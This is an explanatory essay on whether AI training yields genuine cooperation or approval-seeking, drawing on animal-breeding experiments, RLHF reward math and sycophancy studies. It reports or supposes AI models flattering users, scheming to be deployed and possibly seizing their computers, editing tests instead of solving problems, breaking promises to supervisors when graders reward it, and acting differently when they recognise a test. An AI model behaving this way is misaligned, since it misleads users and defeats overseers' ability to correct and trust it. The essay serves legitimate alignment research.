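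If Kulveit is right, two levels are too few to describe how human cooperation developed. Customs about sharing could spread because they helped a group, because they were easy to teach, or because powerful people liked them. Genetic fitness still limited which customs lasted. Mowshowitz gives the example of monastic orders, which stayed small because their members had no children. Parents also reward sharing when they see it, so human kindness comes partly from direct training.

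### Dense feedback and the motive behind an act

The two-level structure explains why people can care about something other than fitness, but it doesn't explain why they care about other people. Lions also inherit drives and learn during their lives, yet male lions kill cubs. If the same structure produced both lions and humans, the difference must come from something else, such as the drives each species inherited and how its members lived.

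Selection can pass only limited information to the brain, which may favor simple motives. If one motive takes 10 more bits to encode than another, a random genome is about 1,000 times less likely to contain it. This could favor real friendship over a long list of occasions when betrayal is safe, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but "take food when hungry" is simpler than either. The limit makes kindness more likely only if kindness is the simplest motive that works.

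*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean the room an inner learner has before the outer process corrects it. Evolution left a lot of slack, while RLHF on every reply leaves little, though it leaves more if a model reasons at length between rewards. A reader objected that the two sides are not divided over slack, because pessimists like Soares would still doubt that people could or would take advantage of low slack to steer an AI well.

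Frequent correction can also fail to change a model's motive. If every partner in training might return the favor, a model that values cooperation for its own sake gets the same score as one that cooperates only to get something back. A million more ratings would make both better at helping but wouldn't help the developer tell which one they have. If both already have the highest possible score, the gradient is zero and training changes neither.

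The developer would learn more about this motive from a few hundred cases with partners who will never return than from a million ordinary ones. However, those few hundred cases would not expose a network that helps only to earn good ratings.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their alignment carries over to a new situation. To test cooperation this way, both agents would need to meet the same partners in training. Otherwise, the agent with more feedback might do better only because it had met more kinds of partners. In the new situation, helping should also require a sacrifice and earn no reward.

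## What breeding animals for behavior shows

Breeding works like natural evolution, except that a person sets the criterion for which animals reproduce. Each animal still does its own learning, so breeding is also a form of bi-level optimization. Experiments with foxes and hens show how much the result can change when only that criterion changes.

### Foxes scored for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness. He suspected that the floppy ears and patchy coats of many domestic animals were side effects of selection for friendliness to people. Lyudmila Trut (1999), who led the research after his death, describes the first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication*.

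Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. The researchers did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any gain in tameness would come from their genes. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where it could approach either the experimenter or other pups. The researchers repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old. Soon afterwards they put it in a class:

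| Class | Behavior toward the experimenter |
|---|---|
| III | Runs away, or bites when handled |
| II | Accepts petting but shows no friendliness |
| I | Wags its tail and whines |
| IE, the "domesticated elite" | Whimpers for attention, sniffs and licks |

The researchers had to add the elite class in the sixth generation. By the tenth generation, 18 percent of pups were elite, and by the twentieth, 35 percent were. In 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, 70 to 80 percent were elite, and even Class III foxes were tamer than the calmest foxes on fur farms.

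Such fast change required strict selection. The researchers typically let no more than 4 or 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females breed. They also swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. They concluded that genes explain about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively a fox reacts to a person. If tameness follows a bell curve and only the tamest 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females breed, the parents average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If their pups inherit 35 percent of that advantage, each generation is about 0.6 standard deviations tamer than the last. Real selection is messier, but a roughly similar rate would still be enough to produce the change within a few decades.

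The foxes' bodies changed as well. After 12 generations, the level of certain stress hormones in their blood was just over half that of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. Ordinary fox pups first show fear of unfamiliar things at six weeks, but the tame pups did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people.

Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2005 that the tame foxes were also better than control foxes at reading human gestures, although nobody had selected them for that skill. A fox that isn't afraid of a person may simply find it easier to watch the person's hands.

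Selection could not produce everything breeders wanted. Fur farmers tried for decades to breed foxes that had pups more than once a year, but failed. Trut's explanation is that natural selection had left little or no genetic variation in this trait. This fits Pope's point that selection can only spread what some members of a population already have.

The experiment increased a tameness that some of the foxes already had. Trut acknowledges that the first foxes were tamer than wild ones, because farmers had been keeping foxes since the beginning of the century. In 2019, critics who traced the foxes' history back to eastern Canada argued that people had overstated both the experiment's conclusions and how regularly domestic animals share the same set of traits. This criticism weakens Belyaev's theory about ears and coats more than it weakens the evidence on behavior. Most of the new physical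 traits were rare even in Trut's account, appearing in from a few foxes per 100 to a few per 10,000.

### Hens selected by the cage

Tameness is not quite cooperation, because a fox that licks someone's hand gives nothing up. A hen that leaves her cage mate alone comes closer to cooperating if pecking the other bird would get her more food.

Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can lower the total number of eggs. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that this happens because the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive. They peck out other hens' feathers and even cannibalize them.

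Suppose nine hens share a cage, and a bully lays 20 extra eggs a year by driving the others away from the food. Each of the other eight lays 10 fewer, so the cage loses 60 eggs overall. A farmer who counts each hen's eggs will still breed from the bully. If her descendants fill the cage, each gains 20 eggs by bullying and loses 80 to the other bullies, so each lays 60 fewer than she would in a cage of gentle hens.

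Geneticists call a gene's effect on its bearer's own performance a direct effect and its effect on another animal an associative effect, according to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*. If the direct effect is d and the associative effect on each cage mate is s, then in a cage of n hens the gene raises total output only when

d + (n − 1)s > 0

For the bully, this sum is 20 + 8 × (−10) = −60. Selecting the best individual layers takes only d into account.

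In an experiment that began in 1982, the geneticist William Muir selected hens by how well their whole cage did, rather than individually. He housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Each cage held nine hens, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. A bully could no longer improve her chances of being selected by harming her cage mates, because if the cage did badly, her family was rejected with her.

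The annual death rate fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third. Unselected hens that lived alone, where no other hen could peck them, died at almost the same rate as the sixth generation, 9.1 percent. Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim the beaks of hens selected this way.

Annual production per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237 eggs. The average hen survived 348 days of the year instead of 169, and laid on 68 percent of the days she was alive instead of 52 percent. Longer survival alone roughly doubled production, and more frequent laying added about 30 percent to that.

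Muir's comparison hens were unselected birds in single cages, so his experiment did not compare group selection with breeding from the best layers. An experiment with Japanese quail came closer. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines of quail that researchers bred for weight while restricting their access to food. In one line, the researchers considered only the direct effects of a bird's genes, and the quail got no heavier while deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. In the other, they also counted effects on cage mates, and weight rose by 0.52 grams per hatch. Each figure is only about twice its stated margin of error, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the bully example.

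Breeders can also create conditions that are rare in nature. Group selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related and seldom move between groups, and survivors of failed groups don't breed elsewhere. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* reports that most researchers consider this combination too unusual to explain how cooperation evolved, though the debate continues. Muir could create it by choosing which birds shared a cage and which cages to exclude from breeding.

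Belyaev selected directly for the behavior he wanted. Muir selected for it indirectly, through survival and egg production, so gentler behavior could spread only because it improved those outcomes. Both methods worked within a few generations, which supports Byrnes's emphasis on what earns reward more than it supports either method over the other. Muir could select on outcomes alone because they included the harm that hens did to each other. AI developers do something similar when they give a team of agents one shared reward.

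### Friendly, hungry or just calm

The tame foxes' friendliness is probably genuine. Elite pups lick people before they are a month old, when they can hardly know that friendliness will decide whether they breed, and their hormonal changes suggest that they are less stressed. But a fox might approach a person out of affection, curiosity or hunger, and the experimenter who scored the foxes was holding food.

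Trut reports that several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days and all came back. She adds that they probably could not have survived in the wild, so they may have returned only for food and not because they missed their keepers. The few pups that she and other researchers raised as pets are better evidence of affection. Trut says these foxes were as devoted as dogs and as independent as cats, and that they formed deep bonds with people. These are the impressions of people who were fond of the foxes, but hunger seems unlikely to explain all of that behavior.

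The foxes do not seem to be as friendly to each other as they are to people. When researchers tested the pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. Selection had made them friendly to humans, who were the ones scoring them. An AI that developers reward only for being considerate to its users might likewise treat everyone else badly.

The hens' motives are even less clear. In a companion paper to Muir's, Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) hypothesized that the selected hens would react less intensely to stress. If so, a hen might leave her neighbor alone because little upsets her, without caring about the neighbor.

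Group selection can work even on organisms without minds. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* also describes an experiment with *Arabidopsis*, a small flowering plant, in which leaf area responded to selection among groups but not to selection among individuals, probably because the biggest plants reduce their neighbors' growth. Breeding from the best groups can reduce that competition, but a plant can take less light from its neighbors without caring about them. Muir's results therefore show that selection can make animals much easier for others to live with, but not that it makes them care about others.

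### Training as a kind of breeding

Paul Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks that if people bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, their descendants would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the program carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. He gives little argument for this opinion and calls the conclusion tentative.

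Other writers on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, have developed the comparison by arguing that a breeder chooses the animals' surroundings as well as which of them breed, much as a developer chooses a model's training text and rewards. On this view, most dogs are a success because they are good companions and helpers, which is what people wanted, even though they don't try to maximize their offspring.

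These writers think training should work even better than breeding, for much the same reasons as Pope, because gradient descent doesn't need a useful variation to appear first and a language model already has concepts that a dog's genome lacks. But even a sincerely affectionate animal might be dangerous if it were powerful enough. A supporter of the comparison admits that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with more loving owners.

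One critic answers with the example of the tiger's orange coat. Deer and other prey have trouble telling orange from green, so selection hid the tiger from them but not from humans, who see bright orange. In the same way, training may improve the behavior that developers check and leave surprises elsewhere. Another reader points out that selection did hide tigers from their prey, so the example also suggests that developers will get the behavior they measure. Both points seem right. How much the surprises matter depends on what developers failed to measure. The snarling fox pups show that this can include how an animal treats everyone except the person testing it.

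A more basic weakness of the comparison is that breeders work through a genome and the animal's own learning, just as natural selection does, so their success is not an example of shaping a mind directly. Breeders also start with an animal that has social instincts. A wild fox pup already whines for its mother, plays with its littermates and has several weeks before it becomes afraid of new things. Belyaev's selection lengthened that period and reduced the animals' response to stress. Breeding for tameness therefore probably worked largely by adjusting inborn drives, which a neural network lacks unless its developers supply a substitute.

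Pretraining may be that substitute. A pretrained language model can already imitate considerate people, so developers also have something to strengthen when they reward consideration. Belyaev, however, was working with tendencies that already made foxes approach people or avoid them. If a model's considerate characters are only patterns of speech, rewarding them may produce more considerate speech and little else.

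## Does rewarding approved behavior teach approval-seeking?

The tame fox pups were gentle with the people who scored them but snarled at each other. A language model trained on human ratings might likewise learn approval-seeking, which means acting to get good ratings, instead of cooperation. The two look different only when raters make mistakes or when nobody is rating.

### From ratings to a reward

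In RLHF, the reward model learns to score replies from raters' choices between pairs of replies. It usually does this with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds that a rater picks reply A over reply B are e^(A's score − B's score). These odds depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change them.

When the rater picks A over B, gradient descent raises A's score slightly relative to B's, in proportion to the probability that the reward model had assigned to the rater picking B. A choice that the reward model had assigned a 5 percent probability therefore changes the gap between the scores 19 times as much as one it had assigned 95 percent.

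Suppose raters compare a cooperative answer with a flattering one in 1,000 cases. They prefer the cooperative answer in 950 cases, but the flattering answer misleads them into choosing it in the other 50. A policy that always cooperates wins 950 comparisons, while a policy that always gives the answer raters will prefer wins all 1,000. If raters never made mistakes, both policies would win all 1,000, and more ratings would not favor either one.

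The effect of the raters' 50 mistakes depends on whether the reward model can distinguish those cases from the rest. If it can't, it gives cooperative answers the same lead in every case, ln(950/50), or about 2.9 points. At that lead, 950 weak pushes to widen it balance 50 strong pushes to narrow it. The cooperative answer then scores higher in all 1,000 cases, including the 50 the raters got wrong. But if the mistakes are all about tax law, which the raters can't check, the reward model can learn to score flattering answers higher on that topic. Random mistakes by raters are therefore fairly harmless, but a model can exploit mistakes they make consistently.

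### Training toward the reward

Developers next train the language model to write replies that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the ideal result. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing reply y, r(y) the reply's score, and β (beta) the strength of the push toward high scores. The trained model writes y with probability

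p(y) = p₀(y) × e^{βr(y)} / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Sycophancy is going along with a user's false belief. Suppose the starting model does this 10 percent of the time and corrects the user otherwise, and that agreement scores one point more than correction. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, so the model agrees 23 percent of the time. With β = 3, it agrees 69 percent of the time. If correction scored one point more instead, training with β = 3 would reduce agreement to about half a percent.

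Agreeing replies vary in score, and so do correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy increases exactly when the average of e^{βr} is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When β is large, a few top-scoring replies dominate that average, so a small amount of very high-scoring flattery can increase sycophancy even if most flattery scores badly. Training changes little if the starting model is already almost certain to correct the user, because there are hardly any agreeing replies to reinforce.

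On this analysis, training a model to maximize a reward amplifies bias already in the reward but doesn't create it. That bias usually comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an agreement penalty from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

### Different motives behind the same ratings

The formula predicts what a model will write but not why. In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model" to predict AI motives. In this model, a motive gains influence over an AI if training selects the behavior it causes. Predicting an AI's motives therefore requires asking which motives would lead to actions in training that keep those motives in control after release.

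Several motives can lead an AI to earn high reward in training. A reward-seeker wants high reward for its own sake. A schemer wants something else, such as long-term power, and earns high reward so that its developers will keep and deploy it. An AI might also have a mixture of narrower motives that together lead to high reward, such as agreeing with users, sounding confident and making software tests pass.

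All of these AIs could behave identically in training, but they would do different things if they later had a chance to take over the computers they run on. A schemer would take the chance if it expected to succeed. An AI that only likes agreeing with people and passing tests would probably have no reason to. A sincere cooperator would do as well as the others in training only if the raters were always right, because it loses the 50 comparisons in which they are wrong.

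Selection can't determine which of these motives an AI ends up with if they all earn the same reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives one reason to expect reward-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer has to repeatedly work out that high reward serves its long-term goal. If that step never changes what the AI does in training, it may disappear, leaving an AI that wants reward for its own sake. Sober and Wilson similarly argued that parents should care for their child more reliably if they want the child's welfare directly.

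### Wanting to be selected

If an AI could come to want reward, it could also come to want something close to reward. *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AIs with any of these goals. One AI might want a high score on its current task, while another might care only about the reinforcement its present action receives. A third might want developers to choose it for deployment, even if that means a lower score now. Redwood Research calls this last type an influence-seeker and considers it about as plausible as a reward-seeker.

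Developers might be able to catch a reward-seeker with an "honest test". They would give the AI full control of its own training in a sealed environment and truthfully tell it that it has this control. An AI that wants only its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even though this reveals that it is a reward-seeker. An influence-seeker would behave well, because developers will not deploy a model that fails the test.

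Such a test works only if the AI believes the developers' offer. Developers who keep retraining their models until none fails may end up with a reward-seeker that no longer trusts honest offers, or with an influence-seeker. Redwood Research expects competition to make this likely, since a company that finds a problem may have to choose between releasing a visibly flawed model, training away the warning signs, and falling behind its rivals.

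In practice, an AI's motives would probably be mixed. An AI that mostly wants approval but also cares a little about people might act on that care once it believes nobody is training it. An AI with a slight desire for long-term power could act on it in the same way. Mixed motives might be better or worse than pure approval-seeking, depending on what the other motives are.

Mallen has since written that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effects of AIs reflecting on their own motives, and that this reflection might be the main cause of what AIs want. A desire for reward may not survive much reflection, because that desire gives little guidance to an AI that controls its own reward and can do whatever it likes. The model also leaves out ideas that AIs might pass to one another after release. The model is most useful for listing motives that could survive a given kind of training,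 but it doesn't give probabilities for them.

### How much flattery raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants. Users challenged their answers by writing, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent.

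The researchers tested whether human ratings encouraged this by analyzing 15,000 pairs of replies that raters had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from those labels. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

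The reward model for Claude 2 showed a stronger bias in a test with 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues had chosen each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, so typical ones would probably have scored lower.

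In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

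The company's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The episode does show that people can approve of a model that treats them worse.

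A larger study suggests that the bias among raters is weaker than these cases imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how far replies agreed with users in three sets of human ratings, and whether the users' claims were valid. The last three columns below give the share of comparisons in which the winning reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less so, in percentage points:

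| Source of ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's ratings, the collection Sharma and colleagues had analyzed, much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, by contrast, often preferred replies that took their side in a quarrel even when their claim was invalid. Ratings evidently depend heavily on who gives them and what the raters have been told to look for.

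Even when raters reward agreement only with valid claims, a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn to prefer agreement with both. The averaging that removed random mistakes in the example of the 1,000 cases would then work against the developers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings they examined, so their study doesn't measure how often this happens.

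Researchers trained a small model on scores from another AI. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as empathy and social harmony, and had Claude write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, they also trained the model on instructions that favored the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favor the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained to favor the opposites.

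The difference was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training. For 20 randomly chosen values, the direction varied. A developer who wants to reward cooperation directly still has to describe it, and a careless description can reward agreement instead.

### Flattery without a wish for approval

A model can be sycophantic without wanting approval. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so imitation must have produced some of the sycophancy. People flatter each other in writing partly because they enjoy approval, a drive Byrnes calls Approval Reward. A model can learn to copy that flattery without having the drive itself.

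Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on Claude 2's sycophancy. The model's feedback on users' work became more biased toward what they said they liked, and it repeated their mistakes more often, but some other forms of sycophancy did not increase. In a separate experiment, the researchers had an earlier model write up to 32 replies to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This made two forms of sycophancy less common. Still, training with a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it, and Claude 2 was still sycophantic after training.

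Reward can also strengthen a habit without becoming the model's goal. Gradient descent reinforces whatever computation led to a high-scoring reply, whether or not that computation involved raters. A sincerely cooperative model that habitually agreed with people about tax law would win all 1,000 comparisons in the earlier example. Its tax advice would be bad, but the habit alone wouldn't make it betray anyone in other situations.

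Optimists can add that the sincere motive may have a head start. Human writing contains far more people who help because they want to than people who help to score well with a hidden grader. Nobody has measured how strongly this affects a pretrained model, but applying the formula for replies to motives gives a rough idea of how much a head start could matter.

Suppose a model is at first nine times as likely to act from sincere concern as from a wish for approval. If raters make no mistakes, both motives earn the same reward and the odds stay at nine to one however long training lasts. If raters make 50 mistakes per 1,000 cases, approval-seeking wins an average of 0.05 more comparisons per case. With β = 10, that advantage multiplies the odds of approval-seeking by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so sincere concern is still more than five times as likely. With β = 60, it multiplies them by about 20,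 which makes approval-seeking more than twice as likely as sincere concern.

Training doesn't really choose between finished characters, so these numbers only illustrate the argument. They suggest that a good starting point can survive a few rater errors under light training but not heavy training. The calculation also leaves out a sincere model with a few bad habits, which would get as much reward as the approval-seeker.

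Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured inappropriate agreement in 14 existing models and found rates from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. Current training methods therefore don't inevitably produce severe sycophancy. When the researchers put a short description of the user before the question, the rate rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and at least slightly in every model.

This experiment doesn't reveal the motive either. A model that wants approval could use the description to work out what the user would like to hear. A model that has merely learned how people talk to someone with those views would also agree more. A better test would change what the model believes its raters want and leave everything else the same:

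| | Raters judge well | Raters have a familiar blind spot | Model learns that its raters now reward the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sincere cooperation** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Still cooperates |
| **Cooperation with a habit of flattery** | Cooperates | Flatters | Mostly behaves as before |
| **Approval-seeking** | Cooperates | Flatters | Changes its behavior |

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

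Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. These versions had received no safety training, and an automatic program graded their work.

The researchers wrote two sets of fictional documents, thousands in all, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same coding task.

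Stating the leaders' opposite preference ruled out the innocent explanation that a model followed the grader's preference to serve its developers. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, the model might have treated the grader's preference as evidence of what the developers preferred.

To do the task, the model first had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. It could then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and succeed. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Beliefs about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 early in training and about 68 late.

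The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behavior. A model that sincerely kept promises would have kept its word in both cases, and one with a fixed habit of breaking them would have done so at similar rates in both. The late version's results therefore fit approval-seeking better than either alternative. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

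The researchers also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Its choices between those other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in some sets and doubtful in others, and it comes from a single training run.

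Another comparison suggests that a narrow bad habit can come with a general tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding problems, where it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues then gave the trained model documents about coding style that never mentioned editing tests. Beliefs about the grader changed how often it used the favored style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. With a different model, Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15.

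These results come from training against automatic checks, so they don't show that human ratings have the same effect. The method also worked less well for models that try to please users. A model deliberately trained to do so still sided slightly more with the grader than with users on three of four sets of tasks, though the researchers suspect that this training had not worked very well. To test RLHF itself, researchers could apply the method to a model before and after training on human ratings, using documents that say raters now prefer either agreement or frank correction.

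### When a model recognizes the test

Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into the models because a capable model can recognize a test. One model, when told about a conflict between grader and users, chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. A more recent model, GPT-5.5, also treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Both models seemed to put users first if judged only by their behavior.

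A model's awareness that it is being graded can weaken training as well as testing. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported trying to train models not to scheme or act covertly. According to Højmark and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, this training generalized significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They call this preliminary support for the idea that such a model learns what graders want in particular settings while its underlying preferences stay the same.

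Reading a model's written reasoning reveals only some of its attempts to please a grader. In tests designed to tempt o3 to please its grader, saved versions of the model wrote about the grader in about 30 percent of attempts but acted to please it in about 40 percent. Højmark and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic, which found internal signs that its model Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

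Implanted beliefs may also stop working. A more capable model might notice that someone had trained a belief into it and hide how it would otherwise act. Even with present models, the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no sign of following its grader, they could not tell whether it lacked that tendency or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

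## Does reinforced cooperation become a general value?

Raters can reward cooperation only in the situations they see, even if they never make a mistake. Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to sell secondhand bicycles, and the assistant's developers reward it for dealing fairly with customers. Later the shop asks it to sell forty bicycles to a dealer whose buyer is another AI. Whether the assistant deals fairly with that buyer depends on what the earlier rewards strengthened.

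### From a reward to a shard

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people acquire values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that activates in situations like those where rewards strengthened it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research center where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. After this happens many times, you have a shard that leads you to seek out your friends.

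The same steps apply to the assistant. A customer asks about a bicycle with a cracked fork, the assistant mentions the crack, and a rater rewards the reply. Training then strengthens whatever in the network made that reply likely. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network according to the rewards its actions earn, the change in the parameters θ is

Δθ = η × R × ∇log π(a | s)

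Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, and R is the reward. As before, η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient.

The next time a customer asks about a worn brake, much of the same computation becomes active, and the assistant is more likely to mention the brake. Rewards for getting good prices build a second shard. When both shards are active, each makes some replies more likely and others less. Shard theorists describe this as bargaining, and it often produces a compromise. For example, the assistant might admit that the fork is cracked and then suggest a more expensive bicycle.

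### What reward does to an agent

In the formula, reward is only a multiplier that determines how strongly training reinforces an action. The network doesn't need to represent reward for this to work. *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2022) therefore rejects the common assumption that a capable agent will end up pursuing reward for its own sake, and instead describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent."

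He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot is thinking about trash at those moments, so the button strengthens its trash-related habits. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no habit of pressing it. It may also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons and leave trash on the floor.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. But Turner points out that a robot rewarded for reaching the only red object in a room would do just as well if its goal were red objects as if its goal were reward.

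This argument is only partly reassuring. Pope says in the essay that the robot might still seize the button to stop people from changing its values. The essay also covers only policy-gradient methods, and *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen thinks many other reinforcement learning algorithms make reward the target.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would not have the concept of reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he acknowledges that language models already have this concept when reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent that mainly seeks reward. He cites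 an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged the model Claude toward rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

A commenter on that essay thinks OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task", even by tampering with the tests, but probably only in some kinds of coding work, which would make this motive a shard too. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest a broader motive, since late in training a version of o3 kept or broke promises according to what it believed the grader rewarded. But those experiments never offered the model reward without a completed task, and Turner defines a reward-seeker by how it responds to that offer.

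If Turner is right, rewarding fair dealing could make the assistant value fair dealing itself, but it could also make the assistant value something else that accompanied the reward. Soares made this objection to Turner's proposal for training an AI to care about diamonds. He expects such an AI to care about things that merely accompanied diamonds in training, and to fill the universe with something that isn't diamond. The bicycle assistant might similarly come to value customers' thanks. Honest service is a good way to earn thanks in a small shop, but a more capable agent could find easier ways.

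### What makes the influence narrow or general

A simplified version of the assistant shows why variety in training matters. Suppose two features of a situation can lead the assistant to disclose a fault: a human customer is asking, and the other party doesn't know about the fault. Each feature present adds its weight to a total, z, and the assistant discloses the fault with probability 1/(1 + e^−z). Each time the assistant earns a reward for disclosing, the weight of every feature present grows by the same amount.

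If every training case involves a customer, both features are always present, so their weights grow together. Suppose training stops when each weight is 2, so that z = 4 and the assistant discloses faults 98 percent of the time. The AI buyer isn't a customer, so only the second feature is present and z starts at 2. If the prospect of a better price subtracts 3, z falls to −1, and the assistant tells the buyer about the fault 27 percent of the time. With a customer, the same temptation would leave z at 1, and the assistant would disclose the fault 73 percent of the time.

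Now suppose the training cases are divided equally among customers, suppliers, charities and neighbors, and each group has its own feature. The other party's ignorance is present in every case, so its weight grows four times as fast as any group's. At z = 4, that weight is 3.2 and each group's is 0.8. The assistant now tells the AI buyer 55 percent of the time, although it has never dealt with an AI. With 100 groups instead of four, it tells the AI buyer 72 percent of the time, almost as often as it tells a customer.

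Variety also strengthens anything else present in every case, including the thought that a rater will like the reply. Turner mentions this possibility in his 2022 essay. If an agent learns many tasks, each task only occasionally strengthens the skills specific to it, but all of the tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward. A developer who wants fairness rather than approval-seeking to become general therefore needs to include cases where the two lead to different actions and reward the fair one.

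The calculation assumes that the network can already tell whether the other party knows about the fault. If it can't, training can strengthen only the response to customers. Turner suspects that learning tends to follow concepts a mind already has. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. Language models already have concepts such as honesty and fairness, but also ones such as customer service, which fit the shop's training cases just as well.

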